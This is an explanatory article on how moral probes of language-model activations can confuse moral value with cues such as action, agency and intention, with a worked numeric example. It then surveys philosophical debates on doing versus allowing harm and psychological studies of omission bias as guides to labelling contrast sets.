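# Separating moral evaluation from action and agency cues in probes of model representations

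## What a moral probe is and how a contrast can mislead it

A moral probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a text describes something morally good or bad, using only the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers use moral probes to find out whether a model represents moral value, how that representation relates to the model's other representations, and whether altering it changes the model's answers. The method requires little data; *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones to build its probe.

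The trouble lies in the sentences. Descriptions of good and bad conduct seldom differ in moral value alone. A sentence about a stabbing has somebody who acts, a body in motion, an injury that the act brings about and, usually, a wish to injure. A sentence about keeping a friend's secret may have none of these. A classifier could separate the two by responding to the wrongness of the stabbing, or just as well by responding to the fact that somebody did something, and its score on more sentences of the same sort might look the same either way. (The word "bad" is itself loose, since it can apply to an outcome, an act or a person who deserves blame. For now it is simply the label on one of two piles of text.)

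### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through successive processing stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the activation at a position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. Many researchers therefore use the activation at the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole text. Others average activations over several positions.

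Each text's activation can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line through this space along which some property is supposed to increase. A linear probe turns a direction into a classifier. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a fixed offset, and classifies the text as "bad" if the resulting score is above zero and "good" if it is below. As Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, only movement along the weight direction changes the score. Two texts whose activations are far apart in other directions can therefore get the same score.

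Two common ways to find the weights both start from a contrast set, meaning the two groups of texts whose difference defines the probe. The simpler one, the difference of means, takes the difference between the average activations of the bad texts and those of the good texts. This gives a direction running from one average to the other, and the usual threshold is the midpoint between them. The other way, logistic regression, adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the difference of means depends only on the two group averages, while the logistic direction depends on all the training activations and can separate the groups better when their averages are a poor guide.

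A probe can separate two groups of texts better and still have a worse direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studies probes for true and false statements, describes a case in which a second property varies independently of truth, along a direction not quite perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression turns away from the second property to avoid its interference, and so also turns away from the truth direction. The difference of means still points along the truth direction because the second property averages out. For new texts drawn from the same distribution as the training texts, the paper also gives a corrected difference of means, which puts less weight on directions along which texts within each group vary a lot.

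That phrase, "averages out", carries a condition. The second property has to be equally common in both groups.

### What a high score establishes

If a probe sorts 95% of new texts correctly, the activations at the chosen layer differ between the two groups of texts in some way that a weighted sum can detect. We can't tell from the accuracy alone what that difference is, and there are cautionary examples from neighbouring fields.

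Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on held-out requests from the same datasets, but a word-counting classifier with no access to the model's activations also scored above 95% on most of these tests. The researchers then had GPT-4o turn the malicious requests into harmless ones with the same grammatical shape, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content on two of the datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This means that much of the signal the probes relied on was the shape of the request.

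Better-matched texts help somewhat. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe requests (killing a Python process, killing a person). The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. On a second collection of prompts, never used in training, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sound harmful. Moral probes have shown similar weaknesses. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, reworded their test scenarios without changing the meaning and found that predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly.

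How well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B onward, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The same procedure produced a probe that worked on both forms only in the middle layers. Tests on plain statements alone would have given no reason to prefer layer 15 to layer 5.

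A probe's accuracy sometimes needs to be compared with what a classifier can achieve from simple features of the prompt, rather than with chance. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) probed for whether a model would follow its developer's instruction or a conflicting one from the user, and reached 0.97 balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two outcomes). A classifier given only the kind of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which way round they were reached 0.80, so the probe added 0.17. Accuracy also reveals little about whether the model uses the signal a probe finds. In the same study, adding the direction that best separated the outcomes to the model's activations as it ran raised the rate of following the developer only from 0.132 to 0.156. Adding a different direction, the average of four separate probes, raised it to 0.530.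 Laubrock found that probes recovered the truth of negated statements almost without error in every model tested, yet several models' answers did not reflect it.

### The cues in moral texts

Here, a cue is any property other than moral value that differs between the good and bad texts and could therefore affect the probe's output. Five cues are very common in descriptions of conduct.

Agency is present when the text presents a person as choosing, intending and controlling what they do, as in "Marta weighed the two offers and picked the cheaper one." Causation is present when the text presents a person's conduct as the source of what happens, whether or not they meant it, as in "Dele's cough woke the baby." Intention is present when the person aims at the outcome, even if they do nothing, as in "Ines saw the gate standing open and left it so, hoping the dog would run off." Bodily activity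 is how much physical movement the text describes, as in "Tom sprinted up four flights of stairs, shouting and waving his arms."

The fifth is the difference between action and omission. An action changes what would otherwise happen: "Rosa switched off the pump, and the cellar flooded." An omission does not change what happens, although the person could have changed it: "Rosa saw that the pump had stopped, left it off, and the cellar flooded." Actions usually involve more bodily movement than omissions, but the distinction does not depend on movement. Someone who jogs past a drowning child omits to help, and someone who kills by pressing a button acts while barely moving.

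People disagree about how much action and agency cues should count in a moral verdict, but the first problem for a probe is that these cues appear unevenly across examples of good and bad deeds. A writer who needs fifty bad deeds will think of theft, assault and fraud, but may well include patience, restraint and keeping promises in a list of fifty good ones.

### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how such unevenness affects a difference of means. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, with u representing moral value and v representing action. Every good text adds u to the activation, and every bad text subtracts u. Every text about an action also adds 4v, while a text about an omission adds nothing along v. Because the model represents the two properties in perpendicular directions, any confusion between them must come from the contrast set.

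Now let the contrast set have equal numbers of good and bad texts, with actions making up 90% of the bad texts and 30% of the good ones. The average bad activation is −u + 3.6v, since 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The average good activation is u + 1.2v. Subtracting good from bad gives the probe direction:

−2u + 2.4v

This "moral" direction points more along action than along moral value. A text's score is −2 times its u part plus 2.4 times its v part. A bad action, at −u + 4v, scores 2 + 9.6 = 11.6. Bad texts average 10.64 and good texts average 0.88, so the midpoint threshold is 5.76.

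| Kind of text | Activation | Share of its group | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | −u + 4v | 90% of bad texts | 11.6 | bad (right) |
| Bad omission | −u | 10% of bad texts | 2 | good (wrong) |
| Good action | u + 4v | 30% of good texts | 7.6 | bad (wrong) |
| Good omission | u | 70% of good texts | −2 | good (right) |

On the original mix, the probe correctly classifies 90% of the bad texts and 70% of the good ones, for an accuracy of 80%. On a set with equal numbers of all four kinds, its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. There it is only detecting actions, since it labels every action bad and every omission good.

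The score still contains some moral information. Bad actions score 4 points higher than good actions, and bad omissions score 4 points higher than good omissions. But changing an omission to an action adds 9.6 points, which outweighs the moral difference. AUC, which many studies report instead of accuracy, would make the probe look even better, at 0.97 on the original mix and 0.75 on the balanced set.

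This result depends on the assumed size of the action signal, which is 4, compared with a distance of 2 between good and bad. In real activations, the signal may be weaker or stronger relative to that distance. The v part of the direction is 4 times the gap between the two shares of actions (0.9 − 0.3), so it disappears when the shares are equal. With a signal of 4, good actions outscore bad omissions once the gap exceeds 25 percentage points. With the gap held at 60 points, the same reversal occurs once the signal exceeds about 2.6.

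### Why logistic regression may not help

In this noiseless example, logistic regression could avoid relying on the cue, because all four kinds of text are present and the u part alone separates good from bad without error. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analyse the same four-point layout in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. When a line can separate two groups, logistic regression trained for long enough approaches the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Here that boundary separates good from bad and does not depend on the cue, however uneven the proportions of the four kinds of text.

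A logistic probe must train for a very long time before the cue drops out. If the weights start at zero and the groups are equal in size, the first training step points along the difference of means, so the probe starts with the mixture of moral evaluation and cue that it should avoid. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the cue's share then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the logarithm of training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. At that rate, halving the share requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The usual penalty on large weights also helps preserve the cue, because it keeps the weights from growing large enough for the cue to drop out.

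Noise removes the guarantee. If every text varies randomly along both u and v, with a standard deviation of 1, a probe that uses only u is right 84% of the time on either set. Marks and Tegmark's correction tilts the probe to −2u + 0.7v here, which raises accuracy on the original mix to 88% but lowers it on the balanced set to 78%. When the moral signal is noisy, knowing whether a text describes an action helps predict its label in the contrast set. Logistic regression tilts for the same reason, and more data of the same kind will not remove the tilt.

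Having few examples makes the problem worse, even when the true signal is clean. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions. One dimension gave the label perfectly. Another, ten times as large, agreed with the label in 90% of cases, and the other dimensions were noise. The classifier fitted the training data without error, but scored below 40% on new data in which the large cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used that cue for most examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. The size of the cue made this a harsh test, but 1,000 examples is generous by the standards of this field. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted probes with 2,049 adjustable numbers to 64 texts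 each. In a set of 48 bad texts with the proportions of the worked example, about five would describe omissions. Only those five and some fourteen good actions would help a probe distinguish badness from action.

Two questions apply to any moral probe, regardless of its accuracy or fitting method: what else differed between the good texts and the bad ones, and did anyone test the probe on texts without that difference?

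## Choosing the target: bad outcomes, wrong acts or blameworthy agents

Researchers have to sort texts into good and bad before they can identify what else differs between the two groups, and texts about omissions are hard to sort. Suppose a man could have stopped a rolling boulder but stayed where he was and let it kill a stranger. The death is bad. Whether the man did wrong depends on how much he would have had to sacrifice to stop the boulder, and on a question philosophers still dispute. How much blame he deserves depends on what he knew and why he stayed put. A label of "bad" could mean that the outcome was bad, the act was wrong or the man was blameworthy, and these judgments don't always agree.

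### Outcomes, acts and agents

How bad an outcome is depends on the resulting state of affairs, not on how it came about. If everything else is equal, a climber's death is as bad an outcome when a landslide kills her as when a shove does. Wrongness applies to what somebody does or fails to do, so judging it requires knowing what else the person could have done and what they would have had to sacrifice to do it. Blame applies to the person and varies with their knowledge, motive and self-control.

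An act can be wrong without the agent being blameworthy, as in an example from Otsuka's work on self-defence. A dignitary sees a hologram that gives her good reason to believe a man is about to assassinate her, and she calmly draws a pistol to shoot him. On Otsuka's account, she is morally responsible for trying to kill him but not blameworthy, because her belief is justified, though false. A probe for wrongness might reasonably flag her conduct, since the man threatens nobody, but a probe for blame should not.

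Foot (1967) gives another example in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Some merchants sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous, and some gravediggers, short of work, passed on the same oil to create orders for graves. Only the gravediggers aimed at the deaths, but Foot counts both groups as murderers. She points out that people can believe intention sometimes affects whether an act is permissible without finding one group more wicked than the other.

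### Four cases and their labels

*If This Is My Body* (Woollard, 2013) describes two cases that are useful for studying omissions. In both, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once, and Victor is trapped nearby. In Push, a boulder blocks the road. Bob pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but then he would not reach the hospital, so he lets it roll. Woollard says most people think Bob may refuse to use the car but may not push the boulder.

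The table below adds a harmless counterpart to each case, and Bob now risks losing a leg instead of his life. If he risked his life, one man would die in every row, so the number of deaths would not distinguish the rows.

| Case | Outcome | Act, if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it | Act, if only outcomes count | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done: Bob pushes the boulder and it kills Victor | Bad | Wrong | Wrong | Heavy blame, unless Bob had no idea Victor was there |
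| Harm allowed: Bob keeps his car out of the way and the boulder kills Victor | Bad | Permissible, if a leg is a high enough price | Wrong | Little or no blame if the act was permissible; more if it was wrong |
| Harm prevented: Bob stops the boulder with his car and loses his leg | Better | Permissible, and more than duty requires | Required | No blame, and probably praise |
| Harm refrained from: Bob leaves the boulder in the road and loses his leg | Better | Required | Required | No blame |

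The two act columns disagree about harm allowed, which directly affects a probe. With outcome labels, one of the two bad texts and one of the two better texts describe actions, so knowing that a text describes an action does not help in guessing its label. But if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, the only wrong act in the table is an action, compared with a third of the other cases. This gap of 67 percentage points is wider than the 60-point gap in the earlier worked example. It comes from the label rather than careless writing, since the four cases combine outcome and action evenly.

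How much Bob would lose by helping also matters. If he stood to lose ten minutes instead of a leg, nearly everybody would call both harmful choices wrong, and a yes-or-no label would no longer track action. A graded label still might, because someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it could rate the push as more wrong.

The benefits in the lower half of the table need not mirror the harms in the upper half. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. On that view, causing a harm is worse than allowing it, but the difference between causing and allowing a benefit matters less.

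### Foot on injury and aid

Foot approached the question of which of the two act columns is right through pairs of cases in which the numbers are the same but the verdicts differ. In one case, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge finds a culprit for some crime, and the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can steer onto a track where one man is working or onto another where five are. Both choices set one life against five, yet most people would have the driver steer towards the one man and are appalled at the idea of the execution.

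One explanation is that the judge aims at a death, whereas the driver merely foresees one. Foot once accepted this but came to prefer an explanation that distinguishes the negative duty not to injure people from the positive duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would have to injure one person to help five, and the duty not to injure is normally stricter than the duty to help.

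To separate the two explanations, Foot changed the case. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so will send lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. The staff would not be aiming at his death, which is of no use to them, but making the gas still seems wrong. Foot concluded that the difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it plays "a quite subsidiary role" in such cases, while the difference between injury and aid is very important.

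Foot thought that allowing harm can be as wrong as causing it. On her view, a man who starves his child to death is as much a murderer as one who poisons his child. But she denied that failing to send food to a distant famine is as bad as sending poisoned food.

The best-known difficulty for Foot comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the problem. The bystander, like the judge, must kill one person or let five die, and yet turning the trolley seems permissible. Some philosophers have inferred that killing and letting die are morally on a par after all. Frances Kamm's reply was to put five people on each track. If the two were on a par, the bystander could please herself, but plainly she must not turn the trolley from five people onto five others. So the difference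 between killing and letting die still counts for something, even if in Thomson's version something else outweighs it. (Thomson later changed her mind and decided that the bystander should leave the switch alone.)

### Rachels's matched cases

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) argued that testing whether killing is in itself worse than letting die requires two cases that are alike in every other way. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his intervention.

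Rachels judged neither man morally better than the other. They had the same motive and the same goal, and he thought it would be no defense for Jones to say that he had only let the boy die. Rachels inferred that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight, either in this case or in medical ones.

Rachels argues that killing seems much worse than letting die because of the cases people hear about. The killings are mostly murders, done for motives such as gain, while the cases of letting die mostly involve doctors acting out of mercy. People therefore learn to associate killing with everything else that makes murders terrible. In probing terms, motive is a cue of the kind contrast sets are meant to control for, and people have attributed its effect to the killing.

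Rachels's question has a weakness. He asked whether Jones's behaviour was less "reprehensible" than Smith's, and supported his answer by observing that either man's conduct would lead one to infer that he is a bad man, which is evidence about the agents. Hill notes in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that critics often accuse people who think killing is worse than letting die of confusing a bad act with a bad character. If that confusion is tempting, Hill argues, two equally bad characters might also make two unequal acts look the same.

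Hill uses a matched pair of cases to support the opposite conclusion. In the first, Jones is about to release a lethal gas when he notices that an unrelated leak will kill his cousin anyway, and he lets that happen. In the second, he patches the leak so that he can release his own gas. Hill finds the second case worse. Opponents reply that the second case only reveals a nastier preference. Hill answers that a preference for killing over letting die is nastier only if killing is worse. For example, a preference for murdering people in green T-shirts rather than red ones would not make a murder worse.

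The answer has some force, but the two cases also differ in other ways. The Jones who patches the leak goes to more trouble and shows more determination, and either could affect a reader's verdict. The extra activity would itself be a cue for a probe.

### Kagan's additive fallacy

Suppose, though, that Rachels was right about Smith and Jones. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, denied that his conclusion would follow. The argument goes like this:

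1. Smith's case and Jones's case differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die.
2. Neither man's behaviour is worse than the other's.
3. So the difference between killing and letting die adds nothing in this pair.
4. So the difference adds nothing in any pair.

The problem is the move from 3 to 4. It would be valid if each factor made a fixed contribution to an act's moral status and that status were the sum of the contributions. A factor that contributed nothing in the bathroom case would then contribute nothing in any other case. Kagan called this premise the Additive Assumption and asked why moral factors should combine by addition rather than by multiplication or in some other way.

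To illustrate how much this matters, suppose malice scores 9, killing 6 and letting die 2, and an act's wrongness is its highest score.

| Situation | Killing | Letting die | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath, with malice | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Boulder, without malice | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Under this rule, Rachels is right that drowning the child in the bath and letting him drown are equally bad, but killing is still worse than letting die unless malice overwhelms the difference. Even if nobody believes the rule, its coherence shows that one matched pair can't establish that a factor never matters.

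Kagan also pointed out that the same kind of inference can support the opposite conclusion. Push and Non-Interpose involve the same death, the same motive and the same cost to Bob, yet most people see a striking moral difference between them. If one matched pair could settle the matter, these boulder cases would prove that killing is worse than letting die, contradicting the bath cases.

The same factor can even add value in one case and remove it in another. In an example inspired by Kant, happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. If it adds 6 units of value in the first case and removes 6 in the second, its average effect across equal numbers of virtuous and vicious people is zero, even though it changes the value by 6 in every case. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, uses the example in a partial defence of adding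 values. The problem comes from assuming that the value of two facts together equals the sum of their separate values, an assumption Brown calls naive and which must be false. Combining a fact with itself changes nothing, but under this assumption it would double the value, so every fact would have to be worth zero.

Brown repairs the additive view by counting the overlap between the facts only once. The value of "virtuous and happy" becomes the value of "virtuous" plus the value of "if virtuous, then happy". Because "if vicious, then happy" has its own value, happiness can make things better when someone is virtuous and worse when they are vicious, while the values still add up. This keeps values additive but does not save Rachels's inference, which requires killing to make the same difference in every case. A probe study can use an interaction term to estimate how much the effect of one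 factor changes with another.

If Rachels's verdict is sound, it supports a narrower conclusion, that killing is not always worse than letting die. Anyone who thinks killing is often worse should explain why it is no worse in the bathroom case.

### Quinn and Woollard on what belongs to a person

Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. On this view, an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can still be equally bad. Quinn made a similar point about break-ins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A good reason can more easily entitle the police than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but police who break in without a good reason act at least as badly as a burglar. Blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm, which are the same for Smith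 and Jones. Neither has any justification, so it makes no difference that Smith, who killed, would have needed a stronger one.

Quinn distinguished positive from negative agency by the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. Agency is positive if that contribution is an action, whether by the agent or by an object serving the agent's purpose, and negative if it is a failure to prevent the harm. Suppose a passenger could stop a train before it crushes someone on the track, but lets it run because it is taking him where he wants to go. On Quinn's account, the passenger kills that person without moving, because the train's action serves his purpose.

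Quinn thought the line mattered because people have authority over their own bodies. If others may kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, his say over his body has no weight, and it in effect belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that other constraints would also give him a say. For instance, a morality could give rights over the upper half of the body priority over rights over the lower half. That would be silly, but Quinn's argument doesn't explain why the constraint should concern doing harm in particular.

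Woollard tries to fill that gap. On her account, an agent does harm when a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it, and allows harm when every such fact is only a background condition. In Push, Bob's shove sends the boulder rolling into Victor. In Non-Interpose, the absence of Bob's car is only a condition that lets the boulder through. When Bob does harm, his behaviour intrudes on something that belongs to Victor, his body. A duty to prevent harm would intrude on Bob instead, by making his body or property available for Victor's use. Woollard argues that nothing truly belongs to a person without some protection against both intrusions, and that this protection comes from a constraint on doing harm together with permission to allow harm when preventing it would require a large sacrifice.

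Woollard accepts that the protection has limits, since a driver may have to take a heart-attack victim to hospital even if it seriously damages the car. A more basic challenge is that some other relation, neutral between doing and allowing, might serve as well as belonging. Woollard replies that only protection against both intrusions properly recognises a person's relationship to their own body. Someone who is content for bodies to serve the greatest need will not be persuaded, but has to accept that nobody's body is really their own. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her later book, also questions the analysis of the sequence, arguing that the account seems to leave out some clear cases of doing harm.

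### Bennett's rejection of the distinction

Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes, so for them doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Jonathan Bennett gave them an argument based on his analysis of the distinction between doing and allowing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an agent's part in a harm is positive if most of the other ways the agent could have behaved would have avoided the harm, and negative if most would not. If I salt a slug and it dies, my part in its death is positive, because almost anything else I could have done would have spared it. If I leave it in the path of a car, my part is negative, because almost anything else I could have done would also have ended in its death.

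Put this way, the distinction seems morally irrelevant, since it is hard to see why it should matter how many other movements would have had the same result. Bennett could also explain why killing seems worse than letting die. When few courses of action would avoid a harm, as in letting die, avoiding it is usually harder, and people rightly judge others more harshly for harms they could easily have avoided. He thought that no moral difference remains once two cases match in difficulty. Effort and sacrifice, like motive, therefore tend to differ between killing and letting die.

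Quinn attacked Bennett's analysis with cases about keeping still. In one, unless Henry moves, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Nearly every movement would save Bill, so Bennett must count Henry's stillness as positive, though most people would say that Henry merely lets Bill die. Bennett answered that people habitually treat stillness as allowing harm because it is so rarely the only way to bring a harm about. In support, he noted that someone sitting on another person's chest can suffocate her simply by not getting up.

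Howard-Snyder's counterexample is harder to explain away. An assassin shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to shoot if the first hesitates. Most of what the first assassin could have done would have ended in Victor's death, so Bennett's test classifies his part in the death as negative, even though he pulled the trigger. Bennett replied that the test should be applied to Victor's dying exactly when he did. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that the second assassin's bullet would have arrived at the same instant.

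These objections weaken Bennett's way of drawing the distinction more than his moral conclusion. A consequentialist can concede that he drew it badly and still demand an account that fits ordinary usage and explains why the distinction matters. Woollard offers such an account. But rejecting the distinction also has unwelcome implications. It would remove the moral objection to bombing civilians whenever the bombing reduced the total number of deaths, and it would make failing to prevent children's deaths from hunger and measles as grave as causing them.

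### Acting is not the same as doing harm

Most of these cases pair doing harm with an action and allowing harm with an omission, but a person can also do harm by omission or allow it by acting. Foot's example of the first is an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up. For the second, Woollard borrows a case from Jeff McMahan in which a thief steals a wallet to pay for an operation that will save him from disfigurement. The owner chases him and takes the wallet back, which merely allows the disfigurement.

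Woollard's own pair is the most useful for a probe. A car stands between Victor and a rolling boulder, and Bob, anxious to get to hospital, drives it away. Woollard says that Bob merely allows Victor's death if the car is Bob's, but does harm if it is Victor's. Bob's movements are the same in both versions, so a probe that detects action should score the two texts alike, while a probe that detects doing harm should separate them. A probe could also separate them by detecting who owns the car, so harmless stories about borrowed cars would help to control for ownership.

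Cases of removing a barrier to harm belong in a test set with their own labels, because philosophers disagree about whether they count as doing or allowing harm. Quinn and Bennett classed them all as doing, others class them all as allowing, and McMahan and Woollard class some as doing and some as allowing. Another group puts them in a third category between the two.

### What to keep and what to remove

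A probe builder who wants to measure how bad outcomes are does not need to settle whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Victor dies whether Bob pushes the boulder or lets it roll, so any effect of action on the score is an error. The contrast set should contain as many actions among its bad outcomes as among its good ones, and the builder should remove any action signal that the probe still picks up.

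When the target is wrongness, removing the action signal can remove part of what the probe should detect. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, only harm done counts as wrong in the table of Bob's choices. To separate that case from the other three, a linear probe needs weight on both harm and action. Without information about action, it can't distinguish harm done from harm allowed, and its accuracy on the four cases is at most 75%, the same as a probe that labels every case permissible. If only outcomes count, harm alone separates the wrong acts from the rest, and putting weight on action is an error.

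A team that does not want to choose between the two views can train the probe on cases where both give the same label, such as harms that the agent could have avoided with almost no sacrifice. It can then test the probe on held-out omissions where acting would have required a significant sacrifice, without calling either answer correct. Annotators also need a precise question. "How bad is it that Victor died?", "Was Bob permitted to do this?" and "How much blame does Bob deserve?" can have three different answers, and annotators who are asked whether something is "reprehensible" must decide for themselves which question to answer.

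A probe for blame should respond to motive and knowledge, which an outcome probe should ignore. It should score Smith and Jones about equally and not mark the deceived dignitary as blameworthy. Even for blame, the difference between doing harm and allowing it can't always be treated as an irrelevant cue. If Bob may let the boulder roll to save his leg but may not push it, he deserves blame only for pushing it, although his motive is the same in both cases.

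## What studies of people show about action, causation, intention and moral judgment

People supply the labels for most moral probes, either as annotators or as writers of the texts, and they judge a harm partly by whether somebody acted. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harm by action as worse than equal harm by omission, or to prefer doing nothing when acting carries a risk. (Calling this a bias implies that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, a claim philosophers disagree about, but the measurements don't depend on whether it is true.) Psychologists' experiments show which cues are associated with moral judgment and roughly how strongly.

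### Vaccines, salad dressing and trains

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine prevents the flu completely but has side effects that sometimes kill. Participants marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything up to 9 in 10,000. The average answer in a group of 20 was about 5.5 in 10,000.

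One variation kept the same choice but changed the cause of the deaths. The vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so a vaccinated child could still die of flu. The average tolerated death rate rose to about 7.1. Ten participants became more willing to vaccinate and one became less willing. Vaccinating is an action in both versions, so participants were responding to what it would cause, not only to the fact that it was an action.

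Vaccination is an awkward test case, though, because refusing a vaccine is an omission that also keeps things as they are. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated not acting from keeping things the same by using scenarios in which something would change unless the person acted. People still preferred not to act. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubted that the vaccine studies had shown a general omission bias. The studies also concern what people would do, whereas a moral probe usually concerns what people think of somebody's conduct.

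*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) asked students to rate the morality of actions and omissions. In one story, John will play Ivan, a much better tennis player, in a final the next day. He knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In some endings, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan chooses it himself and John says nothing. Of 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness protects a guilty driver by either lying to the police or telling them nothing. The silence was rated as less immoral than the lie by 39 students and as more immoral by none. Among students who rated the action and omission differently, the average gap was 28 points on a 100-point scale.

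The researchers then made John's intention clearer. He was about to recommend the dressing when Ivan ordered it. Of 36 new participants, 33 said that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not. Of those 33, 10 still thought speaking was worse, and none thought silence was worse. The share showing the bias fell from 65% to 30%, which suggests that inferred intention accounts for some of the original effect. However, the second experiment also left out the outcome and asked for the judgment in a different way, and these changes may also have contributed to the drop.

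In a third story, acting made the bad choice look worse but didn't reliably make the good choice look better. Sam, a mechanic, can switch a runaway train between two tracks, one with three men on it and the other with two. Of 32 participants, 21 ranked it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to leave it on course for them, and none ranked it better. When the train ended up heading for the two men, ten ranked switching better than leaving it alone and nine ranked it worse.

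In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) found a similar pattern in judgments about feelings. They described pairs of investors who made the same profit or loss, one by switching shares and the other by staying put. When the alternative would have paid better, 68% of 62 students thought the investor who had stayed put would feel better. When the alternative would have paid worse, a small majority chose the investor who had switched. Action and outcome therefore interact, and a probe trained on human ratings may learn this interaction as well as any overall effect of action.

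### How large the effect is

Spranca's participants compared the endings side by side. A language model processes one text at a time, so it is more like a person who sees only one ending. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) tested the tennis and witness stories in this single-ending form with 313 American online participants. Participants still rated the harmful action as more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. They also awarded the victim more compensation when the agent had acted, with differences of 0.53 and 0.40.

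If both sets of ratings are normally distributed with the same spread, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62, which is the probability that a randomly chosen rating of the action exceeds a randomly chosen rating of the omission. This difference is far too small to classify individual judgments, but it is large enough to shift the average label in the same direction in every scenario of a contrast set.

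Yeung, Yay and Feldman's meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found almost the same figure, 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had favoured positive results, though the effect survived most corrections for this. There was also tentative evidence that the effect varies with the agent's role, the kind of outcome and the design of the study.

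One of those design differences, whether people judge cases together or separately, matters for annotation. According to Bartels (2008), when people evaluated two choices together, the total harm influenced their approval but the distinction between doing and allowing did not. Yet Spranca's participants also saw the endings together, and most of them drew the distinction. This may be because the tennis endings involved the same harm, so participants had no difference in harm to attend to. A team that shows annotators pairs of texts should therefore expect a different action effect than a team that shows them one text at a time, but should not assume it knows which effect will be larger.

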